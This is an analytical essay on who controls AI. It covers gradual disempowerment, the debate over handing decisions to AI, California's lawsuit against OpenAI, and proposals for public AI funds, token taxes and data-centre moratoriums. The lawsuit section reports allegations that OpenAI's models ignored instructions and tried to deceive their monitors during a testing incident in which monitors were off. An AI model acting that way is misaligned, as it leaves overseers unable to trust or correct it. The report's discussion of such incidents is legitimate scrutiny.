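One suggestion is that the companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell only products built on them. This raises a concern like Winner's about plutonium. If power stations ran on it, governments would have to guard it from thieves, and he expected the danger to make wiretapping and background checks look reasonable. A model's danger could similarly become the argument for leaving it with two or three companies, and the technology's properties would then help determine who controls it. The restriction might not make the models safer. An Anthropic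 spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the main model in the July break-in was one that OpenAI had never meant to release.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

People can lose influence even if nobody loses control of a particular AI system. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and culture serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to run. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and officials, and newspapers need writers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Drago and Laine make much the same argument about governments' income. Kulveit and colleagues add that losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in another, because firms that grow rich on AI can lobby for laws that favour it.

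Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide 1,000 claims a day and pays 20 people $300 a day each to check them, which costs $6 a claim. A rival stops checking, charges less and wins customers, so the first insurer cuts its checkers from 20 to two. A few years later, nobody at either firm can explain why its AI refuses certain claims. The same shareholders still own each firm and have the legal right to overrule its AI, but they no longer know when they should.

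The pressure in this example comes from competition, as it did when Nottingham hosiers who paid the old prices were undersold. A new owner would face the same pressure, but a law requiring every insurer to check its claims would remove it. The example therefore counts against the view that ownership is decisive, but public control still matters a good deal. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about public control because governments may also come to depend on AI.

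*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That is a large assumption, because people who see that they are losing out can object while they still have votes and jobs. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports a survey this year in which 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. Objecting becomes harder if the losses are spread over thousands of small decisions like the insurer's.

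### Handing decisions over on purpose

Some people in the industry think humanity should hand over certain decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that this view was common among Anthropic's staff. She quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The reasoning is that if self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

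Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI also argued for keeping people in control.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

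Amodei's distinction works well for a cancer drug but is less clear when the task is to make decisions about people. An AI that settles every application for disability benefit is completing a task, but its thousands of decisions together largely determine who receives support. Handing over tasks one at a time could therefore lead to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if nobody voted to be governed by AI.

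The control argument does apply when people deliberately hand decisions over to AI, since somebody has to choose to do so. A parliament that lets AI approve medicines can reverse its decision, at least while it still has people who understand medicines. If a few companies automated whatever is profitable, they would be making a similar decision for everyone else.

### California's case against OpenAI

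Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company is a public nuisance and wants a court to order changes and take away any profits from its risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames the company's internal culture. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

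The two sides disagree about whether to blame the owner or the technology, and each has an interest in its answer. OpenAI looks better if its whole industry has the same problem, and Bonta, as attorney general, can sue a company but not a technology. His case depends on both explanations, though, because he also alleges that OpenAI's models ignore instructions and try to deceive their monitors. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

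OpenAI tested with fewer safeguards to learn what the models could do, because safeguards can mask a model's abilities. That reason does not explain why its monitors were not running.

Bonta's request for the profits concerns who pays for accidents. Suppose delaying a model would cost its owner $500 million and prevent a 5 percent chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage. The delay would prevent $1 billion of damage on average, so it is worth the cost. But if the owner would have to pay for only $2 billion of the damage, the delay would save it just $100 million in damages on average, so it would release the model without delay. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would delay the release. The farmer who bought a threshing machine while his neighbours paid most of the poor relief was in a similar position to the owner who pays for only part of the damage.

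Competition also discourages delay, because a company that waits alone may lose customers to its rivals. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all backed calls for caution, but the industry split in September over a coordinated slowdown, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported.

Owners also control much of the evidence about how well they control their models. METR took no payment for its July investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings. METR now wants companies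 to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

### What each side would have to show

Anyone who blames the technology has to show that the failures continue when the incentives change. The best test would be a public laboratory that sells nothing, is in no hurry and runs every known safeguard. If its models still got out of its control about as often as OpenAI's, ownership would explain little. Showing that safeguards work less well on stronger models would also help, and there is some evidence of this. OpenAI itself published research this autumn which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

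Anyone who blames the owners has to show that owners could control stronger models by spending more time and money. OpenAI's follow-up tests are good evidence that safeguards would have helped in July, but they cover one generation of models. The argument also requires evidence that owners who face lawsuits or strict rules have fewer incidents, and California's suit is too recent to provide any.

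If no amount of time or money can make an AI system controllable, the only important decision left is whether to build it, the same decision Winner described for the atomic bomb. Companies and governments would still make that decision, so power would matter until then and much less afterwards. The insiders who want to stop training new models seem to think their companies already face that decision.

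## Proposals for AI: public funds, taxes and moratoriums

As long as owners can control their AI systems, it matters who the owners are. In 2025 and 2026 politicians, researchers and the AI companies themselves proposed giving shares in the companies to the public or taxing the companies' products. Others wanted to stop data centre construction. Sweden and Alaska had already tried public funds, on very different terms.

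### Sweden's wage-earner funds

From the 1950s, Swedish unions bargained for the same pay rises in every industry. Weak firms had to pay or close, while strong exporters paid less than they could have afforded and kept the rest as profit. LO, the main trade union confederation, wanted workers to get some of that profit back. Its 1976 congress endorsed a plan by its chief economist, Rudolf Meidner (Westerberg 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*). Under the plan, firms above a modest size would give union-run funds 10 to 20 percent of each year's profits, in shares instead of cash.

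The funds' stakes would have grown slowly. Suppose a firm's yearly profit equals 10 percent of the value of its shares, and it gives the fund a fifth of that in new shares. The number of shares then grows by 2 percent a year, and after *n* years

original owners' stake = (1/1.02)ⁿ

This falls to half after 35 years, which fits the estimate of "a few decades" by Ikebe, in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*.

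Meidner told a union magazine that "influence and control are not enough" and that ownership was decisive, a stricter view than most modern admirers of the Luddites hold. But he did not want the state to own industry, because he feared its bureaucracy. Individual workers would have received no money. According to nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s*, the dividends were for training, health and safety, and other collective benefits.

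Partly because of the plan, the Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost power in 1976 for the first time in forty years. Their leaders spent the next seven years weakening the plan. The law they passed in 1983 set up five regional funds, which bought shares on the stock market like any other investor. A small payroll charge and a tax on profits supplied the money until 1990. Union members held seven of the nine seats on each board, but no fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company.

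Together, the five Swedish wage-earner funds could have cast up to 40 percent of a company's votes, but they never combined to do so. In 1990 one of them, a large investor in the clothing chain H&M, proposed a candidate for its board, but the majority owner refused. By the end of 1991 the funds owned 2.6 percent of the Stockholm stock exchange. Government agencies found that their investments had done slightly worse than the market. In *Swedish wage-earner funds*, Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) thought the funds had generally met their financial goals but had given workers little influence over companies.

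A centre-right government came to power in 1991 and abolished the funds, which then held about 20 billion kronor. It put the money into research foundations and two venture capital companies, partly so that no later government could bring the funds back. Firms that had paid the tax received shares in the venture capital companies, one of which, Bure, later invested in privately run schools and hospitals.

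Employers had campaigned hard against the funds, and in October 1983 at least 75,000 people marched against them in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. Public opposition had risen from 38 to 57 percent in the year before the 1982 election, but the Social Democrats still won, and voters ranked the funds only sixth among the issues. Ikebe, writing in New Politics, puts more of the blame on the unions for being too centralised. The employers' campaign and the unions' centralisation may both have contributed. The funds also paid nothing directly to individuals, so few people had a personal reason to defend them.

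Sweden's experience is weak evidence of how companies would behave under worker ownership, because the workers never owned enough to make a difference. It is better evidence of the political resistance such a plan can meet. Business owners mobilised against Meidner's plan years before it could have taken control from them, and they got it reduced to something a new government could sell off in three years.

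### Alaska's dividend

Alaska saves part of its oil revenue in a state fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. According to Equitable Growth's *How does unconditional cash affect the labor market?*, the payment is unconditional for anyone who has lived there for at least twelve months. Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*, puts it at around $2,000 a person.

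One worry about paying people a public dividend is that they will stop working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, estimated what Alaskan employment would have been without the state's dividend. They used a method called synthetic control, which compares Alaska with a weighted combination of other states chosen to match it as closely as possible before the payments began. They found no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent.

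Their explanation is that Alaskans spent the money locally, which created jobs. Employment did better in industries that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere. Some people may therefore have worked less while their spending created work for others. The result is reassuring about payments of this size, but nobody can live on $2,000 a year, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a payment meant to replace wages.

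Alaska's residents share the income from the state's oil through a dividend, which gives them no say over the companies that pump the oil. Rudolf Meidner, who proposed Sweden's wage-earner funds, would have thought this inadequate, but the dividend has lasted more than forty years, compared with eight for the Swedish funds.

### What a stake in AI would pay

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their shares into a public fund. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).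 Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent yearly payout from the fund would give every American more than $1,000. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake of 5 percent in each leading company, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The table compares the two stakes, assuming 340 million people, a 5 percent payout, a value of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic (its valuation in its November share sale) and the $14 trillion that Sanders's estimate implies for all the companies combined.

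| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Anthropic | $75 billion | $3.75 billion | $11 |
| 50% of Anthropic | $750 billion | $37.5 billion | $110 |
| 5% of all the companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50% of all the companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

Altman's version would pay about $2 a week. Even Sanders's would pay only half as much as Alaska's dividend.

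Anthropic's profits are also too small to cover the payout. Its third-quarter operating profit, multiplied by four, is about $7.4 billion. If the company paid all of it to shareholders, the fund's half would come to $11 a person, not $110. The fund would have to raise the rest by selling shares, and if it sold 5 percent of them every year, it would have less than half left after fourteen years. It could keep paying $110 only if Anthropic's profits grew enough to justify its valuation. Chip makers earn far more, so the fund as a whole would do better.

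Sanders says taxpayers would lose nothing if share prices fell, because the public would have paid nothing for the shares. That is true, but people who had come to rely on the payment would still lose part of it.

In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes a more ambitious idea that Altman once had. Every year, large companies would give a public fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after 28. On these assumptions the idea is more radical than Meidner's, whose levy was a fifth of profits. Anthropic is priced at roughly 200 times its yearly profit, so a fifth of its profit is only a thousandth of its value, and Meidner's funds would need nearly 700 years to own half of the company.

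### Funds, basic income and taxes on tokens

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund and describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would pay citizens directly, but OpenAI left open who would put money into it. It would invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, which is sensible because the firms that use AI may gain more than its developers do. In the earlier income-share example, where the labour share halves and total income stays the same, a fund that paid everyone equally would need to own about 16 percent of all the country's capital, of which AI companies are only a part, to keep the poorer half from losing income.

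Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its remedies to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent unemployment, it suggests wage insurance, training grants and allowing existing savings accounts for citizens to hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, it would expand unemployment benefits. It would turn to basic income, new taxes and public wealth funds only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains, according to Fortune.

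If Drago and Laine are right that governments stop listening to people whose work they no longer need, waiting for unemployment to rise would leave workers with the least power when they ask for the largest remedies.

Governments have shown interest too. Donald Trump said in June that the American public could become partners in AI companies, and his administration had already promised to take a stake of up to 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, according to 鲍's article *美国版“AI全民红利”？* on a Chinese financial site. A senior South Korean official proposed a "citizen dividend" after the value of the country's chip companies soared. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund.

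A tax would leave the companies' ownership alone. Governments have a reason to want one, because they raise much of their money from work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, borrow a formula for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income:

maximum = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 30 percent lowers the maximum from 46 to 26 percent of national income.

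One proposal is a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. With a 10 percent tax, a customer who bought $1 of tokens would generate 10 cents in tax. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count against its own records. If that failed, officials would charge a standard rate for that type of model, much as Norway does with oil, and as a last resort they could inspect the model itself. The money would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without AI companies would also get some.

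Firms could avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers, a problem Irwin and colleagues recognise as unsolved. They would exempt businesses' purchases to protect investment, so a bank could replace its clerks without paying the tax. This is a weakness because they present the tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage employers gain by using machines instead of people. The revenue would also be modest for now. Ten percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined worldwide revenue, at last quarter's rate, would be about $32 a year for each American.

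A government could also own computers instead of shares. California passed a law in 2025 to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Officials would decide who could use it, and users would get cheap access. This might help universities and small firms that now rent from Amazon or Google. But Anthropic alone has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, so a public cluster would have to be enormous to weaken the cloud companies' position.

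### Objections to public ownership

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objects that those governments invested money from resources they already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private investors. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, also thinks technology companies are too different from oil for the comparison to work. Sanders replies that AI depends on the collective knowledge of humanity. This is a good reason to give the public a share, but it doesn't explain why the share should be half. Oil also has the practical advantage that it can't move to another country.

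The tax would also discourage investment. Suppose a start-up needs $100 million and has a one in ten chance of being worth $1.5 billion. The average return is $150 million, so the investment is worth making. If the government takes half the shares of any success, the average return falls to $75 million, and nobody invests. A tax that applied only to existing companies would avoid this problem, since nobody can undo investments already made. But Sanders's tax would also apply to new companies once they reached $200 million in sales (Newsday, 2026).

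Irwin and colleagues concede that high taxes drive away inventors and innovative firms, but a company could not escape a token tax on its customers by moving its headquarters. They would also exempt small firms and might delay the tax until AI profits were very large. The United States could still threaten tariffs, as it did when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues reply that a group of countries would be harder to bully than one.

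The most serious objection concerns the state's power. DeHaven argues that a government can't regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. If it fined a company $10 billion while holding half the shares, its fund would lose about $5 billion. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a strong incentive to keep the companies from failing. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned that government ownership could lead to mass surveillance.

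Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government as a shareholder because this would protect them from regulation and Chinese competition. Fortune reported similar doubts about OpenAI's motives when the company published its paper. If these suspicions are right, a small public stake could be worth more to the companies than it costs them.

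Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Sanders's bill tries to limit the danger by making the commission independent and requiring the president to choose its members from a bipartisan list. The alternative is to hold shares without votes, as Amazon and Google do at Anthropic. The public would then receive income without directing the companies, which would largely answer Sacks's objection but not Kimball's. But the public would also give up the power to block a dangerous product, and providing that power is half the purpose of Sanders's bill. Sweden made a similar compromise with its 8 percent limit.

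### Stopping the data centres

In December 2025, six months before his bill, Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres to "give democracy a chance to catch up" (quoted by Nichols). He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later announced a bill to impose one.

Opposition to data centres has grown in both parties. In August 2026 the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on approving them, according to sources cited in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026). Ohio and Virginia have moved to reconsider the tax breaks they had offered to attract data centres. Newsday reports that residents object to the centres' demand for electricity and water and their effect on the environment.

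A local ban can deal with those complaints by stopping the construction of data centres that would use water, but it is much less useful against AI's effects on work. A company in a county without data centres can use a model that runs in another state, and a developer who loses one site can look for another. The small master dressers of Huddersfield had the same difficulty while the big mills kept their frames. The opposition has not visibly reduced total spending either. Byrne puts the industry's new investment at more than £1 trillion.

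A national moratorium would have more effect, because the United States and China host most of the world's AI industry. But a ban on new data centres could also enrich the owners of existing ones, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, unless the government taxed the gain. Suppose existing data centres can supply 100 units of computing, which they sell at $1 each, and customers want 130 at that price. If nobody may build more, the price rises until customers want only 100, perhaps to $1.30, and the owners' revenue rises from $100 to $130 without any new building. A ban would hurt developers such as Anthropic, which rent most of their computers, and could move some of the building abroad, as Ricardo feared machinery bans would.

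### Halt it or own it

Byrne compares the opposition to data centres with the burning of the Albion Mill, London's first steam-powered flour mill, which many people blamed on millers who feared for their trade. He wants the public to help build the machines and share the wealth. People who would rather stop construction often agree that the wealth is unfairly shared, but they doubt that sharing it is enough, because a dividend wouldn't give a translator her work back or protect anyone from an AI system that its owners cannot control.

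Supporters of a moratorium can also argue that a pause might give workers and voters a chance to settle the terms before companies can manage without them. The West Coast dockers got their $29 million because they bargained while employers still needed their agreement. Used this way, a moratorium is a bargaining tactic, closer to breaking frames in Nottinghamshire than to opposing machinery altogether. It works only if somebody has terms to offer when the pause ends and rival countries don't use the time to get ahead. Delay would also postpone any benefits of AI, for example in medicine.

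Anthropic's framework includes a milder version, in which governments would pay firms to displace workers gradually. That would slow the use of AI without limiting its development, so it would not reduce the danger of losing control.

Sanders wants both a moratorium and public ownership, and says the public must be able to slow AI down. His fund would give the public votes to do that, but it would also give every American a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. If a pause cut the value of the companies by a third, the commission would have to explain to 340 million shareholders why their yearly payments had fallen by about $340 each.
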